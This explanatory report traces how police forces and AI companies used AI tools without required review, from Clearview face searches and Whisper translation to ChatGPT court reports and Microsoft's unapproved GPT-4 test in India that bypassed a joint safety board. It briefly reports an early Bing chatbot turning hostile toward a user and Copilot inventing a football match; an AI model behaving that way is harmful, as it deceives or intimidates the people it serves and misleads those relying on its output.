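The participants argued that the risks were manageable because the trial was limited, and that these risks were outweighed by the need to identify offenders and remove children from harm quickly. The force added that the participants had considered privacy through other kinds of risk assessment. Protecting children is a stronger excuse than most people have for using an unapproved tool. It is also an appeal to a higher loyalty, one of the excuses that Siponen and Vance studied.

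Falk rejected the argument, mainly because of the risks to the people in the photographs. Some of them were victims, including children. The images were likely to involve sensitive biometric information, and a match could lead police to make serious decisions about someone. The force had sent the pictures to a company overseas without a contract and without assessing its security, accuracy or safeguards. These risks depend little on how many officers hold accounts. Falk accepted that facial recognition can benefit the public with proper safeguards, but held that the force should have completed a privacy impact assessment first.

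The force also could not produce evidence that anyone had carried out even the short threshold assessment. The people who wanted to use the tool were therefore the ones who judged its risks to be manageable.

Falk also blamed the force's systems. Its written policy made each area responsible for its own privacy assessments and gave the privacy officer's contact details. But the policies did not specifically address free trials, and the training did not explain how to recognise a high-risk project or who had to assess it. At least three participants had received no privacy training in the year before the trial. The regulator had expected more from a unit whose stated aim was to explore "new and innovative solutions".

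Falk ordered both an independent review and updated training because she was not satisfied that the force's own changes would prevent a repeat. *AFP called out for trialling controversial facial recognition software* (Cyber Daily, October 2023) reported that a small group in the force had tested two more face search engines, PimEyes and FaceCheck.ID. Those tests may have been approved, but they show that some in the force still wanted such tools after the Clearview case.

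A stolen list of Clearview's customers included users from the state police in Queensland, Victoria and South Australia as well as the federal force, The Conversation reported. Clearview told the regulator that it had closed all its Australian trial accounts by the end of March 2020, according to iTnews' *Cop-used Clearview AI breached Australians' privacy, investigation finds*.

### New Zealand: approval from the wrong level

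New Zealand Police tested Clearview in February and March 2020. Tom Fitzgerald, the national manager of criminal investigations, told reporters that the high tech crime unit had run about 150 searches on police volunteers and about 30 on persons of interest. RNZ's *Police searched for suspects in unapproved trial of facial recognition tech* (2020) adds that the 30 searches were for only about five suspects. The only successful match was of a person whose photograph had already appeared in the media.

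The unit included people who looked Māori or Polynesian in the test, partly to find out whether the software performed poorly on non-European faces. Fitzgerald said the test confirmed that the software did not work, and the force decided against using it.

The police learned in a few weeks, at no cost, that Clearview was of little use to them, which could be an argument for informal trials. But Clearview drew largely on American sources, so Andrew Chen, a facial recognition researcher at the University of Auckland, was not surprised by the result. A reviewer could have raised that problem before anyone uploaded a suspect's face.

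According to IPCA's *Use of emergent technologies* (2020), an internal governance group had approved the trial, but the Police Executive, the force's senior leadership, had not. The force had also not consulted the Privacy Commissioner or the Government Chief Data Steward. These findings came from a police review that the country's police watchdog oversaw. Earlier reports had suggested that nobody approved the trial. RNZ's *Police trialled facial recognition tech without clearance* (2020) found that neither Police Commissioner Andrew Coster nor Privacy Commissioner John Edwards had known about it.

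The finding about the Police Executive matters more than the fact that Coster didn't know, because New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner describes him as the incoming commissioner at the time, so the unit might reasonably have briefed someone else. The force didn't release its policy on technology trials until September 2020, which may help explain why the governance group thought its own approval was enough. Fitzgerald described the team as well-meaning and said its members now realised it would have been easier to seek approval before testing whether the tool was fit for purpose.

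The New Zealand press office also got its facts wrong, but in the opposite direction from the Australian one. On 7 and 11 May, its spokespeople told RNZ that the trial was still under way, although it had ended in March.

### Canada: 78 uses or 521 searches

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, bought two Clearview licences in October 2019, and its members opened another 17 free trial accounts. The accounts were in five divisions, including the national headquarters. On 29 January 2020, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked the RCMP whether it was using the tool, and the force said it was not. Its privacy staff had consulted its technical experts, none of whom knew about the accounts. The RCMP corrected its answer after the theft of Clearview's client list became public.

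In May the force told the regulator that its members had used Clearview 78 times: 19 times to identify victims, 14 to look for suspects who were evading the police, and 45 to test it on themselves, other consenting people or inanimate objects. These numbers relied partly on officers' memories. Clearview's records contained 521 searches, only 33 of them from the accounts labelled for victim identification.

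The RCMP said that a single use could involve several searches, for example with photographs of the same child at different ages. The regulator thought this conceivable but did not accept that it accounted for the searches. It concluded that the RCMP had not explained about 85% of them, and it could not be confident that those searches were even for professional purposes. The RCMP had publicly said it used Clearview AI mainly to rescue children, but victim identification made up about 6% of the recorded searches.

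The RCMP let its members try new ways of collecting information with local approval, and let supervisors decide whether a privacy impact assessment was needed. It did not tell the regulator that any trial user had broken an internal rule. Some of these trials may therefore have had all the permission the force required, in which case "unsanctioned" may be the wrong word for them. They still lacked the assessment that Canadian government policy requires when uses of personal information change substantially.

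The two paid licences did not lead to an assessment either, so the absence of a bill cannot fully explain why there was no review. The RCMP began a checklist to determine whether it needed a privacy impact assessment in March 2020 and finished it in June, eight months after it had started using the tool. Clearview withdrew from Canada in July, before the force had begun the assessment.

The regulator held that the RCMP had broken the Privacy Act by collecting information that Clearview had gathered unlawfully. The RCMP replied that the Act did not expressly require it to verify that a supplier complied with the law, that it lacked the expertise to do so, and that it had reasonably relied on Clearview's assurance that the images were public. Lack of expertise is a fair defence for an individual detective but a weak one for a national police force. The RCMP never accepted the regulator's view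 of the law, but it agreed to carry out the regulator's recommendations, which included checking suppliers in future.

### Finland and Sweden: units that decided for themselves

In early 2020 a unit of Finland's National Bureau of Investigation tested Clearview to identify possible victims of child sexual abuse. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Finland* reports four users. The unit wanted to cope with a growing workload, according to *Testing of facial recognition software by NBI reported to Data Protection Ombudsman*, a Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health notice that quotes the head of the bureau's cybercrime centre. Staff cropped the pictures to the faces and ran about 120 searches. They followed up the one match with the social authorities, then concluded that the tool did not suit their work.

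The unit had decided on its own to run the trial. The National Police Board, which was responsible for the data under data protection law, learned about the trial from BuzzFeed News more than a year later. The Finnish regulator found that the police had not established beforehand how long Clearview would store the pictures or whether it could pass them on, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Finnish SA* (2021). The regulator reprimanded the National Police Board and ordered it to notify the people it could identify in the pictures and to ask Clearview to erase the data.

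Swedish police received a heavier penalty. They told IMY, Sweden's privacy regulator, that a few employees had used Clearview without prior authorisation. IMY found that the police had processed biometric data unlawfully and failed to carry out the required impact assessment, and fined them SEK 2.5 million (about €250,000). The regulators in both countries held that police leadership had a duty to make sure employees knew the rules, and did not excuse the police authorities because staff had acted on their own.

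### The United States: 1,803 agencies

No regulator produced a comparable account of the American trials. The best evidence is a dataset that a confidential source gave to BuzzFeed News, covering searches from 2018 to February 2020. Reporters limited their list to publicly funded agencies where someone had run at least one search. According to BuzzFeed News' *Your Local Police Department Might Have Used This Facial Recognition Tool*, they corrected misspelled names and wrong locations where they could confirm them, and removed organisations whose existence they could not confirm. They also filed more than 140 public records requests and asked every agency for comment. Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed the data.

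The resulting list had 1,803 agencies, including police departments, military branches and a few schools. BuzzFeed News reported that more than 7,000 people had used the tool to run almost 340,000 searches.

| Response to BuzzFeed News | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Confirmed that employees had tested or used Clearview | 337 |
| Denied any use | 210 |
| Did not respond | 1,159 |
| Not in any of these groups | 97 |

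Another 69 agencies first told BuzzFeed News that their employees had not used Clearview, then looked further and found that they had. If all 69 are among the 337 confirmations, about a quarter of the agencies known to have denied it at first were wrong. Some of the remaining 210 denials may also be wrong.

Police in Chula Vista, California, were among those who first denied using Clearview AI. "Our officers can't sign up for something like that on their own," a captain, Eric Thunberg, told the reporters. He later found that a small number of officers had signed up on their own in 2019 and used the tool to investigate threats against schools. Police in Tacoma, Washington, also denied using it at first, but one officer had run nearly 800 searches during a year-long free trial.

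Not every agency in the dataset ran an unsanctioned trial. Only 34 agencies told BuzzFeed News that they had found employees using Clearview without approval. In Wilson's Mills, North Carolina, the police chief personally opened an account, and a sheriff in Ohio did not mind that two detectives had tried the tool. The number of searches is also a poor measure of police work, since it includes demonstrations at trade shows and officers looking up their colleagues. The data ends in February 2020, so it misses any agency that started later.

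Five federal agencies told the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, that they had not used Clearview between April 2018 and March 2020, although their presence in the dataset implied that they had. A BuzzFeed News article reposted on Stare Into The Lights My Pretties reported the contradiction. Either the data was wrong or the agencies did not know what their staff had done. The second explanation is plausible because, in the Canadian case, the company's records contained far more searches than the police had reported.

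A third possibility is that some leaders knew more than they admitted. Reason argued that certain organisations, notably the New York City Police Department, appeared to be claiming ignorance to hide a closer relationship with Clearview. More than 40 people in that department had run over 11,000 searches, the most of any agency in the dataset. That is a lot of activity for managers to overlook, though it does not prove they knew.

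In Los Angeles, a deputy chief confirmed that more than 25 officers had used the tool in ways that were "not authorized". In Alameda, California, elected leaders voted in December 2019 to ban facial recognition, but police continued to use Clearview until at least February 2020 without city officials knowing. An instructor at a National Guard training centre in Washington state registered without permission and then added the software to a course for police officers, which could have spread it to other forces.

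Some officers also considered leaving Clearview out of their case reports. In November 2019 an officer in Springfield, Illinois, asked a peer in Gainesville, Florida, whether to name the program or "keep it vague". The peer suggested a general phrase about investigative techniques. A supervisor or defence lawyer reading such a report would have had no reason to ask whether anyone had approved the tool.

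### Which step of the review failed

| Force | Who agreed to the trial beforehand | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Federal Police | No recorded approval | Threshold assessment, privacy impact assessment, security check |
| New Zealand Police | An internal governance group | Approval by the Police Executive, outside consultation |
| RCMP, Canada | Local approval, under the force's own rules | Privacy impact assessment, central tracking |
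| National Bureau of Investigation, Finland | The unit itself | Approval by the National Police Board, checks on data storage |
| Swedish police | Nobody | Authorisation, impact assessment |

In Australia, Finland and Sweden, staff started using the tool without taking it to the people who could have ordered a review, so more reviewers or stricter standards would have made little difference. New Zealand's team did take its idea to a governance group, but the matter went no higher. Canada's rule was weak because it relied on each supervisor to recognise a privacy problem, and none of them did so for any of the 19 accounts.

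Many American police departments may have had no approval process for officers to skip. Jameson Spivack of Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology told BuzzFeed News that in most cases neither laws nor internal policies governed how police used facial recognition. Where that was true, an officer could open a trial account without the chief's knowledge and break no rule.

The Australian and Finnish trials and the RCMP's paid licences also shared the purpose of identifying victims of child sexual abuse. Staff who do this work have an unusually strong reason to try anything that might help, and few colleagues would want to slow them down. But the searches involved some of the most sensitive photographs a police force holds, so these trials were among those that most needed an outside check, even though they had the best motives.

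Such a check could have been simple. Utah's Department of Public Safety tested Clearview too, and its leaders asked how and where the company got its photographs. They could not verify the answer and turned the product down.

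## What happened when public servants began using chatbots and transcription models?

Most of the officers who tried Clearview AI were using a tool that nobody senior had reviewed. Chatbots and transcription models have led to more complicated cases, because employers often approve them for some tasks and staff then use them for others. Within about a year, New Zealand Police investigators broke the limits on a model the force had vetted, and some also put evidence into public services the force had never approved.

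### New Zealand: a translation tool and its limits

Whisper is a speech recognition model, released by OpenAI for anyone to download, that can transcribe a recording in the language spoken or translate it into English. New Zealand Police started using it in 2024 while investigating the killing of Shulai Wang in Auckland, according to Pennington's *Police AI* (2026), an RNZ article based on hundreds of pages of internal emails and reports. Officers had 250 hours of intercepted calls in Mandarin and not enough time with interpreters, and they feared that several targets would flee. Whisper did in 10 hours work that would have taken a person about 750 hours and cost about $50,000.

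That comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it was, because human translators still had to validate anything used as evidence. Officers used the model's output to find the conversations that mattered. But sorting the calls was the urgent problem, and other teams soon began using automated translation too.

The force set up a formal test only after that spread had begun and its transcription staff had become alarmed about their jobs. During the test, officers could use Whisper for translation, but not to transcribe English, and not on Māori or Pacific languages. It is unclear who approved the first use in 2024. The force had banned generative AI in May 2023, according to *Acceptable Use of Generative AI* (2025), a presentation by Chen, the force's chief adviser on technology assurance.

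An evaluation after six months found that officers had broken the rule on English many times. Investigators in Waikato had also used AI to generate a document for disclosure in legal proceedings, although the force's papers repeatedly warned against using AI for evidence. Pennington's *Police say they're assessing how to use emerging technology* (2026) adds that frontline investigators had translated conversations in te reo Māori. The High Tech Crime Group had warned early on that "ongoing compliance is beyond current resourcing".

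Accuracy may have been most at risk when officers used the tools on te reo Māori. Officers still used one AI system that was 45% inaccurate on Māori and Pacific languages, according to Pennington's *New Zealand Police restart AI trial after officers misused unapproved models*. The figure may not refer to Whisper, and it is unclear what counted as an inaccuracy. If it means that nearly half the words were wrong, the output would be unsafe even for sorting calls, because an investigator who doesn't speak the language could discard an important conversation that looked irrelevant in translation.

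In March 2025 the force stopped using Whisper, except in one-off cases that needed three sign-offs. Several of these exceptions were for transcribing English from hundreds of prison phone calls. Investigators had just got into trouble for doing the same thing without sign-off, which was a breach of the tool's approved scope.

In what was probably a financial case in 2025, some investigators extracted WeChat conversations from phones and put 350,000 lines of Chinese material into Google Translate, which is not a secure platform for police work. They wrote in an email that they needed to grade the material quickly before passing the important parts to translators, or the investigation might run for years and damage the force's reputation. Other staff took evidence home and processed it on personal devices. According to Chen, police systems blocked free online generative AI tools at the time,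 but such a block may not cover a translation website and does not apply to a personal laptop at home.

Whisper returned in October 2025 as part of Cellebrite, the software police already used to extract data from phones. Police had begun using Whisper in 2024 without detailed audit controls, though they agreed that the logs should record more. In July 2025 the Security and Privacy Reference Group, which approves or rejects proposals under the force's trial policy, noted that the planned Cellebrite version had no standard operating procedures, audit controls or training materials. The group also wrote that police were not considering publishing any reviews.

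Pennington reported that the High Tech Crime Group later used the approved system for nine months with additional controls. But in October 2026 it was still unclear how the force audited Whisper's use. New Zealand Police have committed to disclosing approved generative AI tools, where appropriate, on a public list of their technology. The list's October 2025 edition did not mention translation, though it may have been too early to include a tool that returned that month.

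### The dispute over tighter controls

Detective Inspector Stuart Mills, who evaluated the test, argued in March 2025 that officers should keep Whisper despite the breaches. Mills considered automated transcription and translation "essential" and wrote that further restrictions "would likely hinder its effectiveness". Mills thought the breaches carried serious security and privacy risks, and called them "unfortunate but not unexpected" given the pressure on investigators. Mills also predicted that investigators without a permanent approved tool would turn to unsecured translation services.

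Investigators broke the rules after losing Whisper, which fits Haag and Eckhardt's hypothesis that blocking shadow IT drives it into secrecy. The support is modest, because Mills wanted the tool back and had reason to blame its absence, and investigators had already broken the rules while they had it. The lack of an approved translator may explain the uploads to Google Translate, but it cannot explain the English transcripts.

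Kathryn Dalziel, a barrister and privacy law expert, told RNZ it was "absolutely unacceptable" that police took data home and loaded it into open source systems. Mills also thought these workarounds risky, but used them to argue for giving investigators a better tool. Dalziel's objection applies however busy the investigators were. The people in the recordings bear much of the risk and had no say in it. The greater danger lies in sending evidence to a service or device that police do not control, rather than in using open source software. Whisper is open source too, and an organisation can run it on its own machines.

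Mills's argument is strongest against controls that make an investigator wait. In July 2025, when each use still needed special permission, a detective constable wrote, "Man what a process trying to get this approved!" The argument is much weaker against better logs, because recording who processed each file, and in which language, would take an investigator almost no time. Somebody would have to read those records, though, and the High Tech Crime Group had already said that it lacked the resources to keep up. That shortage is a reason to pay for checking or to limit the number of users, not evidence that checking makes the tool less useful.

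### Victoria: a court report drafted with ChatGPT

Around September 2023, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to draft a report that the Children's Court needed to decide whether a young child required protection. The parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the state's privacy regulator, OVIC, describes the case in unusual detail.

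The report stated that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. Later it cited the doll as evidence of the parents' strengths, because they had provided "age-appropriate toys". It also played down the sexual violence in the case by calling it "alleged misconduct", and some of its sentences made no sense. A team manager reviewed and approved the report. About a week after it went to the court, a lawyer for the department noticed the odd language and the poor risk assessment, and suspected that ChatGPT had been used. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. The errors did not change any decision about the child.

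The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the writing look more professional, but denied entering personal information. The department's logs showed visits to the website but not what staff typed there, so nobody could check. OVIC still found it more likely than not that the worker had entered names and other personal details. Names appeared often in the passages that looked machine-written, and colleagues indicated that the worker had typed in clients' names when showing them how to use the tool. A person trying to save time would also probably not have removed every identifying detail and then put them all back.

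The missing prompts also make it hard to know why the report so badly misjudged the doll. OVIC thought that ChatGPT had received information about the case and failed to understand the context. The worker may instead have mentioned toys but left out what the father had done. Either way, the worker and the manager had both passages in front of them and missed the contradiction.

The department told OVIC that its controls included an acceptable use policy for technology, online training in privacy and security, and a code of conduct. In May 2023 it had also held three sessions that covered the risks of generative AI, but only for managers and leaders. It had no specific rules about when staff could use such tools, no training on them for ordinary staff, and no technical restrictions on access. OVIC concluded that the department had seriously breached two privacy principles, one on the accuracy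 of personal information and one on its security.

It is less clear whether the worker knowingly broke a rule. The department pointed to several provisions of its technology policy that the worker had breached, and later described the use as unauthorised. OVIC replied that staff could not be expected to work out from general policies whether they could use a new kind of tool. The department issued guidance on generative AI on 25 October 2023, probably a few weeks after the worker drafted the report. It told staff not to enter client or case information, but also to do their own risk assessments. That left the judgement to the person who wanted to use the tool, as in the Australian Federal Police's Clearview trial.

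The worker's colleagues had known about the ChatGPT use for three or four months, possibly longer. Senior staff later reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled within a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them, in documents such as court reports, case notes and risk assessments. The count is rough because reviewers relied on signs such as American spelling, grand vocabulary and overly positive descriptions, such as a mother's "unwavering dedication", and sometimes disagreed about whether they were seeing ChatGPT or poor casework. A worker who edited the output carefully would have left few signs.

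The department called the court report an isolated incident, which is hard to reconcile with the 100 cases or with the nearly 900 staff who had opened the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. OVIC ordered the department to stop child protection staff from using such tools.

A public chatbot can create privacy problems even when its output is correct. OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) warns that the information staff enter is likely to be stored outside Victoria, often under weaker privacy laws. It also treats personal information generated by a chatbot as newly collected. The department was therefore responsible both for what the worker typed in and for the false information ChatGPT generated about the parents. Simpson Grierson, a New Zealand law firm, believes the case would probably have had the same or a similar outcome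 under New Zealand's Privacy Act.

### England: two investigations in Derbyshire

Derbyshire Constabulary, an English police force, became the subject of two AI cases in 2026. The cases appear to concern different officers, and neither has produced a finding of wrongdoing.

Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reported that a police officer was being investigated for allegedly perverting the course of justice. The force said in June that the officer had allegedly used AI systems to create evidential material in a number of cases. It had removed the officer from frontline duties and made no arrests. Irish Legal News's *England* cited sources who alleged that the officer had used a chatbot to prepare victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors, prompting it to maximise the impact of the statements and to produce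 material likely to support charges. By late August, several rape convictions were under review, but the officer had not been charged.

In its June statement, the force did not identify the chatbot or say whether officers had permission to use it, so the case may involve an unapproved tool or the misuse of an approved one. If the allegations are true, any lack of approval would be a minor part of the wrong, because officers may not slant evidence even with approved software.

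The second case, a misconduct investigation by the Independent Office for Police Conduct, fits the definition of a scope breach much more closely. The office handles serious complaints against police in England and Wales. In May 2025, Derbyshire police approved Microsoft's Copilot assistant for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising information, on condition that officers did not enter operational, sensitive or personal data. A senior detective allegedly used it to form policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions in criminal investigations, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026). The detective also allegedly entered sensitive operational and personal information. An internal review led the force to refer the matter to the watchdog on 23 June 2026, and the investigation began in August.

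Derbyshire allowed officers to draft reports with Copilot, but not to use it with operational or personal information. Police reports usually contain such information, so an officer who followed the condition strictly could use Copilot for little beyond administrative documents. That would not excuse the alleged use for decisions about risk, but officers could easily break the condition when drafting reports, and some may do so without noticing.

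### A pause, and an invented football match

In June 2026 Alex Murray, who heads the national Police.AI centre, said that some forces had received instructions to stop drafting court statements and similar documents with AI, because its reliability was in doubt. Murray did not know of any prosecution that had collapsed over the misuse of AI. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) describes a broader request that forces in England and Wales pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work.

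The pause does not necessarily mean that officers had acted without permission. Murray wanted forces to assess AI systems properly before using them in criminal justice, but a manager can approve a tool without such an assessment. Police.AI is itself developing AI tools to prepare and check case files, with pilots in 2026 and a national rollout planned for 2027.

West Midlands Police used false information from Copilot in material it prepared on a proposal to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from a match against Aston Villa in November 2025. The information described trouble at an earlier Maccabi match that never took place. The affair contributed to the chief constable's decision in January 2026 to retire early.

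It is unclear whether West Midlands Police had approved this use of Copilot. Police Professional calls it "misuse", which could mean that somebody broke a rule or only that nobody checked the answer. Without evidence that the use was unapproved, the case should not count as an unsanctioned trial. The football match that Copilot invented is not such evidence, because an approved tool can make the same error just as easily.

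Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, argues in Police Professional that someone has to check AI-generated material against the original evidence. Reading it and finding it reasonable is a much weaker safeguard, as the manager's sign-off in Victoria showed. Thorne accepts that proper checking would take up some of the time AI saves. Asking the chatbot to explain its output is no substitute, because the explanation may be made up too.

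### Where no rule exists

Some American police officers already use free public AI tools, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. It warns that a service that trains its model on users' inputs may later reveal those inputs to other people. Whether such use is unsanctioned depends largely on the officer's department. In *Are your employees using AI tools you haven't approved?*, Handlogten (2026) searched for guidance on shadow AI in policing and found none from state attorneys general, the state offices that oversee criminal justice data, or intelligence-sharing centres.

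Handlogten also searched the FBI's June 2026 security policy for criminal justice information. The words "artificial intelligence" appeared once, in a passage about detecting malware, and the policy had no rule on generative AI. An officer who pastes a case file into a chatbot may still break general rules about protecting that information. But a department without its own AI policy cannot assume that a higher authority has written one.

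New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment abandoned work on an AI policy in March 2026, according to Pennington's *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended* (2026). That month it also first tried using AI to draft ministers' replies to letters from the public, and received a recommendation to use AI "across all common processes". Staff had raised concerns about governance, risk assessments and Māori control over Māori data, but the ministry did not tell them it had dropped the policy. The ministry sanctioned the trial of ministerial replies, but an employee who now tries something similar independently has fewer rules to consult, and a manager has less basis for objecting.

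### Why scope breaches are harder to see

Using an unapproved tool leaves at least one clear sign, the connection to it. If an organisation has approved no outside chatbots, any visit to one is worth asking about. Employers want staff to visit approved tools, but a list of websites visited may not distinguish a detective who opens Copilot to summarise a training manual from one who opens it to decide how dangerous a suspect is.

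Finding the breach therefore requires someone to look beyond the visit, and how far depends on the limit.

| Limit on the use of AI | Case | What a checker would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the recording | Whisper, New Zealand | The language of each file, which software can usually detect |
| Kind of data entered | Copilot, Derbyshire (alleged) | The text of each prompt, and how sensitive it is |
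| Purpose | Copilot, Derbyshire (alleged) | What the officer used the answer for |
| Use of the output in court | AI-generated document, Waikato | Which documents in a case file came from AI |

Officers broke the ban on English many times in six months, although it should have been the easiest of these limits to enforce, since a computer could have flagged most of the offending recordings. Limits on what the tools may be used for are much harder to enforce, because the purpose may never appear in the prompt. An officer can ask Copilot to improve the wording of a risk assessment and, in the same conversation, accept a suggestion that changes the conclusion. The officer is then using Copilot to make a decision as well as to draft.

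New Zealand Police were trying out Copilot Chat with 250 staff in March 2025. Chen described the tool as "very hard to limit by use case". The force's new policy allows it to restrict each tool to particular tasks, teams or levels of risk, and requires an audit of use every six months. The force planned to monitor prompts in real time but had not yet started.

One alternative is to limit what the tool can access. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes a search assistant that New Zealand Police were trialling in June 2026, which can access only the force's internal instructions. It has no access to information about the public, so it can't retrieve a suspect's file even if an officer phrases a question carelessly. This works for a narrow tool, but a general assistant that accepts documents from users still depends on them to choose the right ones.

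Colleagues are less likely to notice a scope breach too. An unfamiliar website on a detective's screen might prompt a question, but Copilot looks normal in an office where everyone has it. An AI use inventory doesn't help much either, because the tool is already correctly listed. Whaikaha's *Request regarding planned use of AI* (2026), a letter from New Zealand's Ministry of Disabled People, says that the ministry's approval process also covers using an already approved tool in a different way. But the process can start only if someone recognises that the new use is different.

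The output sometimes reveals a breach, but only if it is strange enough. In Utah, AI software picked up the sound of a Disney film and wrote in a police report that an officer had turned into a frog. A person caught the mistake before anyone submitted the report. The praise for "age-appropriate toys" in the Victorian report was a far more serious error, but it sounded like ordinary casework and a manager missed it.

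Approved tools can make suspected misuse easier to investigate, because an employer can keep records of what staff enter into them. The Victorian department, by contrast, had no way to recover what its worker had typed into a personal ChatGPT account. The watchdog investigating the Derbyshire detective plans to examine about thirteen months of Copilot use. If the force kept the prompts, investigators may be able to find out what the detective asked and when, even though the alleged breaches apparently went unnoticed for much of that time.

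## Have trials escaped review inside AI companies?

At least one trial has escaped review. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before the safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved the test. Two later cases, at xAI and Anthropic, involved people bypassing a company's controls but fit the definition of an unsanctioned trial less well. No regulator has published an investigation of any of the three, so the evidence is weaker than for the police trials and consists mainly of journalism, court testimony and short company statements.

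### GPT-4 in India

The board Microsoft bypassed was the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that it and OpenAI had established the board's processes in 2021, well before any law required them. The two companies defined capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in a further product. Reviewers would consider safety and alignment (whether the model acts as its makers intend) and look for capabilities that nobody had yet identified.

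Microsoft put GPT-4 into Bing for some users in India before the model's release and without their knowledge. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an investigation that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in The New Yorker in April 2026. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. Microsoft also told the British government that the board had reviewed GPT-4. That may be true of the public launch in March 2023, which came after the test in India.

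The police who tried Clearview were individual officers or small units who skipped a step their employer required. In India, Microsoft skipped a step it had agreed with its partner. Some of the Microsoft staff who ran the test may not have known about the board, but the company had helped design it, so it cannot claim, as a detective might, that it didn't know about the requirement.

OpenAI's directors did not hear about the test from either company's management. An employee asked Tasha McCauley, an independent director, whether she knew about "the breach" in India as she was leaving a board meeting, according to a New Yorker passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Windows Central, summarising an earlier Wall Street Journal report, gives much the same account without naming the director. The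 New Yorker and the Journal may have relied on the same people, so their agreement is only modest confirmation.

It is less clear how much Altman knew at the time. Madhyamam Online reports that Microsoft had not told OpenAI's leadership about the test, but also that OpenAI had advised against it. If both are right, either someone below the leadership gave the advice without telling the leadership, or Microsoft asked about a possible test and never told OpenAI that it had started.

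In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, said publicly that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint and that Microsoft denied it. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, told The New York Times that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4, but Microsoft later confirmed that they had. OpenAI responded to Kokotajlo and other critics by saying it was "proud of our track record".

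Microsoft's first denial was therefore wrong, as were those of the Australian Federal Police and dozens of American police departments. Shaw may have repeated what colleagues told him, but a company that runs a search engine keeps much better records of the software it uses than a police force whose officers opened free accounts on their phones.

At least one Indian user noticed something wrong before the new Bing's public launch in February 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that an early version of the chatbot turned hostile towards the user, named Gupta, months before it unsettled a New York Times columnist in a similar way. When Gupta talked of sharing screenshots, the chatbot called this "a futile and desperate attempt". But Gupta may not have been using GPT-4. Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India since late 2020.

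Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said after the columnist's exchange that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That is a reasonable argument for testing with real users, but users in India had already reported this kind of behaviour, and the public version still had the problem.

### Why a low-risk breach mattered

An early GPT-4 in a search engine could insult people and give them false information, but it was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The lack of reaction was more concerning. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told The New Yorker that the episode "just was kind of completely ignored".

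A safety board can stop a release only if people expect consequences for going around it. Responding to a breach that involves a fairly harmless model is a chance to establish that expectation when little is at stake. If nothing happens, staff may conclude that approval is optional and still think so when a more dangerous model is ready. Directors could reasonably have decided that a test of a search chatbot did not deserve much of their time, but they had no chance to do so because nobody had formally told them about it.

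The blogger thezvi also sees lasting technical harm, because accounts of "Sydney", the chatbot's code name, ended up in the text used to train later models. This harm is hard to blame on the unapproved test, since most of the writing about Sydney followed the public launch, which would probably have prompted it even without the test.

### Approvals that nobody had given

A model can also miss review if a senior person says it does not need one. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in Musk v. OpenAI, a lawsuit that went to trial in spring 2026, that Altman had incorrectly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

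McCauley gave similar testimony about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Sarkariforms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a copy of a Business Insider article, describes the dispute as one over that model's launch in India. This probably merges two events, since the Bing test took place about a year before GPT-4 Turbo existed. A local court report in Piedmont Exedra describes the GPT-4 Turbo allegation without mentioning India.

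A third such allegation appears in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. It says that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but that Helen Toner, another director, later learned it had approved only one. Toner said publicly in 2024 that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions" (Fortune, 2024).

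If these accounts are right, the engineers who released the models may have believed they were following the rules. The New Zealand detectives who tested Clearview were in a similar position, because they had approval from a governance group that could not give final approval. The obvious safeguard is for staff to get each approval in writing from the body that grants it, rather than rely on a colleague's report of the decision, though an employee would find it awkward to insist on this if the colleague were the chief executive.

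The witnesses were not neutral. McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman, Murati now runs a competing company, and Musk, who called them, owns another. David Schizer, a law professor, testified as a paid expert that a board should not tolerate such conduct, but his opinion rested on facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume. Murati and McCauley both testified under oath, though, and gave similar accounts of being misled about a review. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle whether any model skipped review.

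### The changes to Grok's instructions

A released model can also change without review. xAI, Musk's AI company, makes Grok, a chatbot that replies to users on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other subjects.

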